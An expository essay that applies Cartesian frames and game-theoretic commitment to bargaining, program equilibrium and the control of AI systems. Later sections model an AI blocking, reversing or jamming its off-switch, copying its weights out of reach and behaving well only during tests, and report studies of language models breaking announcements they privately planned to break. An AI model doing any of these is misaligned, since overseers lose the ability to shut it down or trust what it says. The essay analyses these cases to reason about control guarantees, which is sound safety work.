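Every committed agent has a morphism to its original, so at best it ties with the original. In the earlier example of a deal that both sides must accept, an agent that commits to refusing ties with its original, because it has fewer options but the other side's answer no longer matters. Garrabrant points out that the environment could produce the same small table by promising to refuse. Schelling's buyer gets a better response from the seller, without gaining options or facing fewer bad environments.

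### Alice throws away her steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. These are Alice's utilities, and Bob's are the same with the roles exchanged:

| Alice | Bob goes straight | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **straight** | −10 | 2 |
| **swerve** | −2 | 0 |

Suppose Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window. The bottom row disappears, but both of Bob's columns remain. She could previously guarantee herself −2 by swerving, and now she can guarantee only −10. The committed Alice ranks strictly below the original, because a morphism from the original frame to the smaller one would need a column of the original in which both manoeuvres give her 2, and there is no such column.

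Adding probabilities doesn't change this as long as they stay fixed. If Bob swerves with probability p, going straight earns Alice 12p − 10 on average and swerving earns her 2p − 2. Going straight is better only if p is above 0.8, and then she would go straight anyway, so she gains nothing by giving up swerving. If p is below 0.8, giving up swerving lowers her average payoff. The same holds for any frame, since the best of some of the rows can't beat the best of all of them.

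A commitment can therefore help only if it changes the probabilities. If Bob sees the wheel fly out of the window, he can choose between −10 and −2, so he swerves and Alice gets 2. Without the commitment, each driver swerves with probability 0.8 in the only symmetric equilibrium, and Alice gets −0.4 on average.

### Bob's reply as a column

In the prisoner's dilemma, the sum of Alice's two committed frames contained unwanted columns in which Bob's move depended on hers. The same sum for Chicken is:

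| | Bob goes straight | Bob swerves | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **committed to straight** | −10 | 2 | −10 | 2 |
| **committed to swerving** | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The last column contains Bob's best reply to each commitment. He swerves if Alice can't, and goes straight if she has promised to swerve. Schelling's argument depends on this column, which isn't in Alice's original table, so the extra columns of ⊕ are useful here.

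We can also compare committing with staying free by adding Alice's original frame to the frame in which she can only go straight. In this sum, Bob sees whether she has committed, and if she hasn't, they choose at the same time.

| | Bob always swerves | Bob never swerves | Bob swerves only if she commits | Bob swerves only if she stays free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **commit to straight** | 2 | −10 | 2 | −10 |
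| **stay free, go straight** | 2 | −10 | −10 | 2 |
| **stay free, swerve** | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The first two rows describe the same manoeuvre, but in the third column it earns Alice 2 if she has committed to it and −10 if she hasn't. So frames can represent a situation in which giving up an option helps, but they can't single out that situation. The table treats all four columns equally, and in two of them a committed Alice crashes. To single out the third column, we need to know what Bob prefers and assume that he acts on it, and Alice's frame contains neither.

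### Seeing and believing a commitment

Bob must also learn of the commitment in time. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, so whoever makes the first firm offer wins. If the two sides bargain by letter, and a promise binds from the moment of signing, their letters can cross and leave them committed to incompatible positions. In Chicken, both drivers would throw away their steering wheels and crash. Because Bob can't respond to a letter he hasn't received, the columns in which he responds to it are again spurious. The advantage may go to a side known to be out of reach, because no message can deter it from committing.

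Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates the first mover's advantage. For example, suppose Bob is certain that Alice will swerve and knows that reports about her are occasionally wrong. If he hears that she has thrown away her wheel, he dismisses the report and goes straight. Committing would then get her −10 instead of −2, so she swerves, as he expected.

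Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) argue in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this result depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has one that nearly preserves the leader's advantage. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* varied signal quality across four versions of a similar game, and experienced players' behaviour didn't support Bagwell's prediction.

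A small cost of observing the leader's action raises a similar problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, this cost makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the action were invisible. If Bob is already confident about what Alice will do, he has no reason to pay to check. A frame has the same columns whether reports are wrong once in a thousand times or half the time, so it can't distinguish slight noise from heavy noise.

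Bob must also believe that Alice can't or won't go back on her commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that reneging is impossible or costly. Deleting rows represents only the first case. Schelling's buyer can still pay $17,000, so the bet changes the row's payoff instead of deleting the row. The change matters only because the buyer dislikes losing $5,000. The bet's effect also depends on the third party, whom the seller could pay to release the buyer.

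Finally, it matters which commitments are available. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders who can commit only to certain sets of actions. If the sets divide the leader's actions into intervals, the leader's payoff lies between those of simultaneous play and full Stackelberg leadership. With other collections of sets, the leader may get less than the lowest payoff from simultaneous play. This result is relevant to the formula 1_S ⊸ C because the formula can express a promise to keep some sets of rows but not others.

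### Turns in time

*Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post in Garrabrant's series, shows how a frame can represent turns. In its example, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Yosef's frame has eight rows, because he can combine either first digit with any of four rules for the third: always pick 0, always pick 1, copy Zoe's digit, or pick the opposite. It has four columns, because Zoe can always pick 0, always pick 1, copy Yosef's first digit, or pick the opposite.

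Zoe's four columns correspond to Bob's four columns in the sum of Alice's two commitments. If the number had only two digits, Yosef's frame would be the sum of a frame in which he must pick 0 and one in which he must pick 1. So the frame represents the order of moves and what each side can observe through the policies it allows each side.

Garrabrant then describes a moment in time by grouping together all the worlds whose histories agree up to that moment. To get Yosef's frame after the first digit, we externalize that digit, which moves the choice into the environment. The new frame has four columns, one for each pair of first and second digits, and 16 rows, one for each way the third digit can depend on the first two. Yosef has more rows than before, even though he has made an irreversible choice. He no longer controls the first digit, but he can now observe the second. Garrabrant proves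 that, in general, an agent controls less and observes more as time passes.

Externalizing a choice gives a different account of irreversibility from deleting rows. If we externalize Alice's choice of manoeuvre in Chicken, she has one row left and four columns, including columns in which she swerves. Deleting the row for swerving removes the worlds in which she swerves. The post favours a view of time in which worlds only become distinguishable over one in which they drop out. It doesn't cover which policy Bob or Zoe would choose, and it lists preferences as a topic for future work.

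Garrabrant later judged in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) that frames mostly fail to capture a meaningful notion of time. That paper replaces the division into agent and environment with a set of worlds split into any number of factors. A set with two factors is in effect a frame that doesn't record which factor is the agent.

### Games with preferences

*Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (Vannucci, 2024) adds preferences to Chu spaces. It extends Vannucci's 2007 work and covers three ways of describing a game. The coalitional form describes what each group of players can bring about. The strategic form also describes how they can do it, and the extensive form adds when. In the strategic form, each row is a combination of all the players' moves, each column is an outcome, and an entry is "yes" if those moves lead to that outcome. Chicken has four rows, one for each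 pair of manoeuvres. This form singles out no player as the agent, so if Alice gives up swerving, two rows disappear.

Each player has a preference ordering over the outcomes, and a morphism between games must respect these orderings. Vannucci also describes what each player knows about the others' preferences. This matters for Schelling's argument because Alice should throw away her steering wheel only if she has good reason to think Bob would rather swerve than crash.

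We still need a rule that predicts how the players will behave, such as one that selects the equilibria of each game. Vannucci calls this a solution rule, and observes that such rules usually ignore the morphisms between games, apart from a few special cases in the literature. But morphisms make ⊕ a sum and 1_S ⊸ C a commitment. So even when the model includes Bob's preferences, the part of the theory that corresponds to linear logic usually doesn't cover the step from Alice's commitment to Bob's reply.

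### Programs that read each other

Schelling's commitments have to be visible and binding. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) gets both properties by having players submit programs that act for them. A computer runs each program as submitted, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. A program that ignores the other and always goes straight is an ordinary commitment. If Alice can submit only programs of this kind, and Bob can submit any program that reads hers, her table is the sum of her two committed frames.

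The interesting cases are those in which both programs read. Consider a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. These are Alice's utilities for three possible programs:

| Alice's program | Bob's always cooperates | Bob's always defects | Bob's cooperates only with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **always cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
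| **always defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **cooperate only with a copy** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If both players submit the third program, both cooperate and get 2. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can do better by changing programs alone, so this is a program equilibrium. Session types also prevent a program from reversing a choice, but here the content of one program's commitment determines what the other does.

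Tennenholtz generalises the result. Each player has a lowest payoff that the others can hold them down to. Every achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player at least this much results from some program equilibrium. In Chicken the lowest payoff is −2, so there are program equilibria in which Alice gives way, in which Bob does, and in which both swerve. The theorem excludes only the crash and other outcomes that leave a driver below −2, so it doesn't determine who wins.

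Bad equilibria also remain. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) assumes that players can always submit programs that ignore the other side. Any equilibrium of the original game is therefore still an equilibrium, because each player can submit a program that always plays their move from that equilibrium. For example, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

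The copy test is also fragile. One extra space in Bob's program would make the texts differ and lead both programs to defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, so that programs that behave alike are treated alike. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing other programs was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored the opponent's code. The paper's own game replaces code with strategies in plain prose, which a language model interprets.

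### Experiments with language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes language models cooperate when each is told to maximise its own points. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four games in which individual and collective interests conflict, among them the prisoner's dilemma. Their average payoff was 0.07, on a scale where 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates. It rose to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, 0.70 when they could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan was public, and 0.80 when they could agree on contracts.

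These contracts add payments that depend on what the players do, without deleting any rows. If anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma must pay the other player 2, then cooperating always earns 2 and defecting always earns 1. But both players need to agree to the arrangement. Tewolde and colleagues note that earlier theoretical work showed that payments each player promises alone don't produce cooperation in this game.

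In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 scenarios about AI risks, each with the structure of a standard two-player game, including 379 based on Chicken. They tested six models on the scenarios, with and without added text describing arrangements such as non-binding messages or binding contracts. Both arrangements improved results on average across all the games, but not in Chicken. There, models that were told the other side would swerve often went straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts.

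If Alice assumes that Bob will swerve, only the right-hand column of her table remains, and going straight earns her 2 instead of 0. Bob reasons the same way about her. Each makes the assumption that should follow from the other's commitment, but neither has lost the option of going straight.

In Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, the models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move and then chose one, with no penalty for breaking its word. The same model could be reliable in one game and not in another:

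| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

Where the rates were highest, the agents had already planned in private to break over 90% of the announcements they broke. But breaking an announcement wasn't always selfish. In a game where diners split the bill, Llama agents usually announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left the whole group better off. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often in this game, but they ordered the expensive meal.

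Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, and the resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Such an announcement removes no rows from the speaker's table. Whether the listener should delete a column depends on which model is speaking and which game they are playing.

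## What does the reading add about control of AI systems?

An operator who may need to switch off an AI system can't rely on what the system says it will do, since language models often don't do what they say they will. The operator needs an option that works whatever the system does. Frames suit this question better than they suit bargaining, because what an agent can guarantee depends on the entries in its table, not on anyone's preferences.

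### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

For a frame C = (A, E, ·) over W, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines three collections of sets of worlds:

- Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : for some a in A, a·e is in S for every e in E}
- Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : for some a in A, a·e is outside S for every e in E}
- Ctrl(C) = Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C)

The four worlds of the umbrella example have 16 subsets. With the two-row table, the person can ensure seven of them but controls only two, {ur, us} (carrying the umbrella) and {nr, ns} (leaving it at home). A person who looks out of the window first can ensure nine and controls four. The two additional subsets this person controls are {ur, ns}, where the umbrella matches the weather, and {nr, us}, where it doesn't.

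If there is a morphism from C to D, D's agent can guarantee everything that C's agent can. This includes preventing S as well as ensuring it, so D's agent also controls everything that C's agent controls. But one agent can match another's guarantees without a morphism, as in the example of the two mining robots, so it is better to compare Ensure(C) with Ensure(D) directly.

Garrabrant also expresses control with a connective. Let 2_S be the frame 1_S ⊕ 1_(W∖S), where W∖S is the set of worlds outside S. Its agent decides whether the world will be in S, and its environment settles the rest. Because ⊕ is a coproduct, a morphism from 2_S to C consists of a morphism from 1_S, which picks a row of C whose worlds are all in S, and a morphism from 1_(W∖S), which picks a row whose worlds are all outside S. The options of 2_S ⊸ C are the morphisms from 2_S to C, so C's agent controls S exactly when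 2_S ⊸ C has at least one option.

### The same idea in game theory

Game theorists call a group of players α-effective for S if it has a joint strategy that leads to S whatever the others do, which is the same as ensuring S. A weaker condition, β-effectiveness, requires only that for each thing the others might do, the group has some reply that leads to S. In a table, this means that every column has an entry in S. The mining robot with ore in one shaft is β-effective for ore but not α-effective, because each column contains ore but neither row is all ore.

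Transposing the table connects the two notions. An agent is β-effective for S exactly when its environment, treated as the agent of C∗, can't prevent S. Ensuring S requires more than this, so no set is in both Ensure(C) and Prevent(C∗). The mining robot shows that a set can be in neither.

Marc Pauly's coalition logic, from the early 2000s, builds a formal language on α-effectivity. The formula [G]φ means that group G can ensure φ. One of its axioms says that if one group can ensure φ and another group with no members in common can ensure ψ, then together they can ensure both. Teams formed with ⊗ obey this axiom. If Alice's option a ensures S and Bob's option b ensures T, then every entry in the team's row (a, b) is in both S and T, because each entry equals both a·h(b) and b⋆g(a).

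Under another axiom, all the players together can ensure anything that isn't already ruled out. Teams formed with ⊗ can violate this axiom, as happened when the two players with buttons were combined by the tensor and couldn't save the Earth. Coalition logic avoids this by taking every group's powers as given, whereas ⊗ derives a team's powers from its members' tables.

### An off-switch

Suppose an operator can press an off-switch or leave it alone, and the AI system can either comply with the switch or block it.

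| Operator | system complies | system blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | off | running |
| **leave alone** | running | running |

The operator can prevent "off" by leaving the switch alone but can't ensure "off", because the system can block the switch. The table of outcomes is the same as for the deal that both sides must accept, with "off" in place of "deal". An operator whose switch the system can block therefore ranks equal to an operator with no switch.

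The system's frame is the transpose:

| System | operator presses | operator leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **comply** | off | running |
| **block** | running | running |

By blocking, the system ensures that it keeps running, which is why the operator can't ensure the opposite.

Now suppose the designers make blocking impossible. The system's table loses its bottom row, and the operator's table loses its right-hand column:

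| Operator | system complies |
|---|---|
| **press** | off |
| **leave alone** | running |

The operator now controls whether the system runs. What one side commits to, the other side assumes, as with Jack's promise to vote for the party. But people can also assume a commitment that no one has made. An operator can delete the "blocks" column from a planning document at any time, but the guarantee is real only if something has deleted the corresponding row from the system's table. The models that crashed in the Chicken scenarios made this mistake when they assumed that the other side would swerve.

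### Power cuts and copies

In the umbrella example, adding a single column for a meteor strike removed all of the agent's control, and assuming no meteor restored it. Even with that column, the agent could ensure {ur, us, m}, meaning it carries the umbrella unless the meteor strikes. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* mentions the possibility of counting everything an agent can ensure as its output, which would avoid the odd result that an agent has no outputs if something could have stopped it from existing.

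The off-switch shows why it matters which of the two notions we use. Suppose the system always complies, but the power might fail:

| Operator | power stays on | power fails |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | off | off |
| **leave alone** | running | off |

Because of the power cut, leaving the switch alone doesn't guarantee that the system runs, so the operator no longer controls anything. But the operator can still ensure that the system is off, which is what safety requires, though a hospital that depends on the system would need a guarantee that it runs.

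An extra column with "running" in both rows does more harm, because the operator then can't ensure "off". There is such a column if a copy of the system might be running on a computer that the operator can't reach.

A laboratory that runs a model on its own servers can stop the process without the model's cooperation. The operator's table then has no "blocks" column, unless the model can interfere with the servers. If someone copies the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) to another company's servers, the table gains a column for an unreachable copy. No promise from the original model can remove that column, because the column doesn't depend on the original model.

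### A promise to leave a way out

Ruling out blocking doesn't guarantee any particular outcome. The "comply" row contains both "off" and "running", so any S that keeps "comply" also keeps "block", and the designers can't express this restriction with the commitment formula 1_S ⊸ C.

With S = {running}, the operation Commit^∖S keeps only the rows that contain at least one "off", so it deletes "block" and keeps "comply". In effect, this commits the system to leaving the operator some way of stopping it, which is close to what people want from an off-switch but too weak.

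Suppose the system could reverse the switch, so that it runs if the operator presses and stops otherwise. That row contains an "off", so Commit^∖S keeps it, and the operator faces this table:

| Operator | system complies | system reverses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | off | running |
| **leave alone** | running | off |

In each column, the operator has an action that stops the system, but no single action works in every column. The operator is therefore β-effective for "off" but cannot ensure it.

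Monitoring would help here. If the operator can find out which policy the system follows before touching the switch, the operator can press it when the system complies and leave it alone when the system reverses the switch. This strategy adds a row to the table, and the result is "off" in both cases. More generally, an agent that can see which column it is in can ensure anything for which it is β-effective. But monitoring doesn't help against a system that blocks, because the column for blocking has no "off" entry.

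We could instead describe the worlds in more detail, so that they record whether the operator pressed the switch. Suppose the system can also jam the button so that nobody can press it:

| System | operator tries to press | operator leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **comply** | press, off | no press, running |
| **block** | press, running | no press, running |
| **reverse the switch** | press, running | no press, off |
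| **jam the button** | no press, running | no press, running |

"Never keep running after a press" is now a promise about outcomes. S contains every world except "press, running", and 1_S ⊸ C deletes the options "block" and "reverse the switch". But it keeps "jam the button", because if nobody can press the button, the system never runs after a press. The operator still can't ensure that the system stops.

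Narrowing S to the two worlds that "comply" can produce doesn't help, because jamming produces one of them every time. We would have to record the attempt to press as well as the press, and we can't tell from the formula which details we have left out.

### Can the system tell that someone has pressed the switch?

To comply, the system has to behave differently depending on whether the operator presses. In terms of frames, it has to observe the press. Its frame then splits into a product C₀ & C₁, as the umbrella table did for the person who can look out of the window.

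Suppose the system can't jam the button. C₀ has a single column for pressing, and C₁ has a single column for not pressing. In each, the system can run or stop. Their product is:

| System | operator presses | operator leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **always run** | press, running | no press, running |
| **always stop** | press, off | no press, off |
| **comply** | press, off | no press, running |
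| **reverse the switch** | press, running | no press, off |

The operator chooses between C₀ and C₁, and the system has a plan for each. Without observation, only the first two rows would remain, and neither lets the operator control the system. So this system can't comply unless it can observe the press, but observation also lets it reverse the switch. Designers who want a working switch have to provide the observation and then remove some of the rows it adds.

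The product also shows the limits of testing. Let S be the worlds in which the system is undergoing a test. If the system observes S, its frame splits into a part for tests and a part for everything else, and its rows include every combination of a plan for tests and a plan for everything else. Good behaviour in every test therefore rules out no plan for afterwards. In practice, the same trained network produces both halves of the plan, so test results are some evidence about how the system will behave outside tests. A frame can't represent this evidence, because it only lists the available rows and doesn't record how likely each one is.

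### Observing and influencing

An agent can't both observe and control the same set, provided its frame has at least one environment. The reason is that observing S requires every column to lie wholly inside S or wholly outside it:

1. Suppose some column e has an entry in S, from option a, and an entry outside S, from option b.
2. If the agent observes S, it has an option c that copies b when the world is in S and copies a when it isn't.
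3. If c·e is in S, then c·e = b·e, which is outside S. If c·e is outside S, then c·e = a·e, which is in S. Either way there is a contradiction.

So if the agent observes S, its choice doesn't affect whether the world is in S. It can then ensure S only if every column is inside S, in which case it can't prevent S.

Observation in this sense is a stricter condition than ordinary observation, and a more useful one for an off-switch. If the system can jam the button, the column "operator tries to press" contains both a press and no press, so the system doesn't observe the press, however good its sensors are. The same is true if it can talk the operator out of pressing. Requiring the system to observe the press therefore means requiring it to have no influence over whether the press happens.

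The definition is less helpful at the other extreme. Once the designers have removed every row except "comply", the system has only one option and counts as observing everything under the definition, because any two of its options are the same. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* accepts this consequence and describes a powerless bystander as having the most observations possible and an agent that decides everything as having the fewest. The definition measures an agent's freedom to make its choices depend on something, which may have little to do with the information inside the agent.

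Observation is also all or nothing, so an agent missing even one conditional policy doesn't observe S. Garrabrant gives an equivalent definition that may be easier to relax. It replaces the product with a team, C₀ ⊗ C₁, in which one member can influence the outcome only when the world is in S and the other only when it isn't. For the switch, one member decides what the system does after a press and the other decides what it does otherwise. Garrabrant prefers this version because we can make sense of a member with a very small influence outside its own part, whereas the product treats worlds outside that part as if they didn't exist.

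### Checking the theory

Mistakes in the theory matter more if people use it to argue that a system is safe. The error in Garrabrant's withdrawn claim about what a sum controls went unnoticed because the proof seemed too easy to write out. Garrabrant called this "the danger of 'Trivial' proofs". One reader of the posts set out to formalise the results in higher-order logic so that a computer could check them.

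In HOL, this reader needed the collection of all frames to be a set. The collection is too large to be a set if it includes infinite frames and also contains, for every two frames, the frame whose options are the morphisms between them. Restricting the theory to finite frames avoids this problem. Garrabrant thought this restriction would lose little, though a later version with randomised strategies might need infinite frames.

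A machine-checked proof would show that the theorems follow from the definitions, but not that the operator's table includes a column for every way the system might respond.

### The cost of computing with frames

A computer can easily check a guarantee if it has the table. To find out whether the operator can ensure "off", it looks for a row with no "running" entry. Even a table with a thousand rows and a thousand columns has only a million entries.

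Comparing two agents is harder. If each has ten options, there are 10¹⁰ ways to map one agent's options to the other's. A computer can quickly check whether the environments can be matched up to make a given map into a morphism, but it may have to check a great many maps. Garrabrant knows of no efficient general method and conjectures that the problem might be NP-complete. If it is, no method is fast for every pair of frames unless P = NP. Questions about off-switches mostly avoid this search because they concern the rows of one table.

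The bigger obstacle is the size of the table. Each row is a complete policy, so a system that reads n yes-or-no signals and gives a yes-or-no answer has 2^(2ⁿ) possible rows. With ten signals, that is 2¹⁰²⁴, or more than 10³⁰⁸. Nobody can write out such a table, so any practical use has to group policies together, as the word "comply" does above. Much of the argument then depends on how the policies are grouped.

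### What are a trained model's options?

It is also unclear which rows a trained model should have. We could include everything the surrounding software allows the model to output. A guarantee that covers all those rows would hold however training went, but most of them are things the model would never do. Or we could include only the policy the trained network follows. The system then has one row, but nobody can work out that row from the weights. Rohin Shah cautions that frames are a way of thinking about agency and don't give us a way to find agents inside a neural network.

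The choice affects what counts as a commitment. Software that rejects forbidden tool calls, as the Concordat library does, deletes rows from the larger table. Training a model to respect its off-switch makes it less likely to block the switch, but doesn't delete the row for blocking unless we can show that the model will never do it. Frames therefore describe restrictions enforced from outside the model better than dispositions the model has learned. They also don't describe learning itself, during which the network's policy keeps changing.

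The theory also leaves out probability, so a system that almost never blocks the switch has the same "block" row as one that often does. Garrabrant and colleagues list probabilities over environments as future work, and note that these would let the theory express that an agent maximises expected utility.

They also hope that frames will help with questions about groups, such as which subagents most need to stay aligned with the whole. Frames can already answer part of this. The operator and the system can together ensure "off" if the operator presses and the system complies. But the system alone can prevent "off", so the operator needs its cooperation. Whether the system will cooperate depends on its values, which aren't in the table.

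Cartesian frames appear to have had little direct use in AI research in 2025 and 2026, although related questions are still open. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on a reference frame, but it doesn't give a rigorous mathematical definition of a reference frame. Cartesian frames could supply part of that definition, since they let us divide the same worlds between agent and environment in many ways. The paper also calls for principles for choosing among reference frames, for instance by how well they predict or explain what a system does. Garrabrant's theory has no such principle, so a table in which the atmosphere is the agent is as valid as one in which the agent is the operator of an off-switch.
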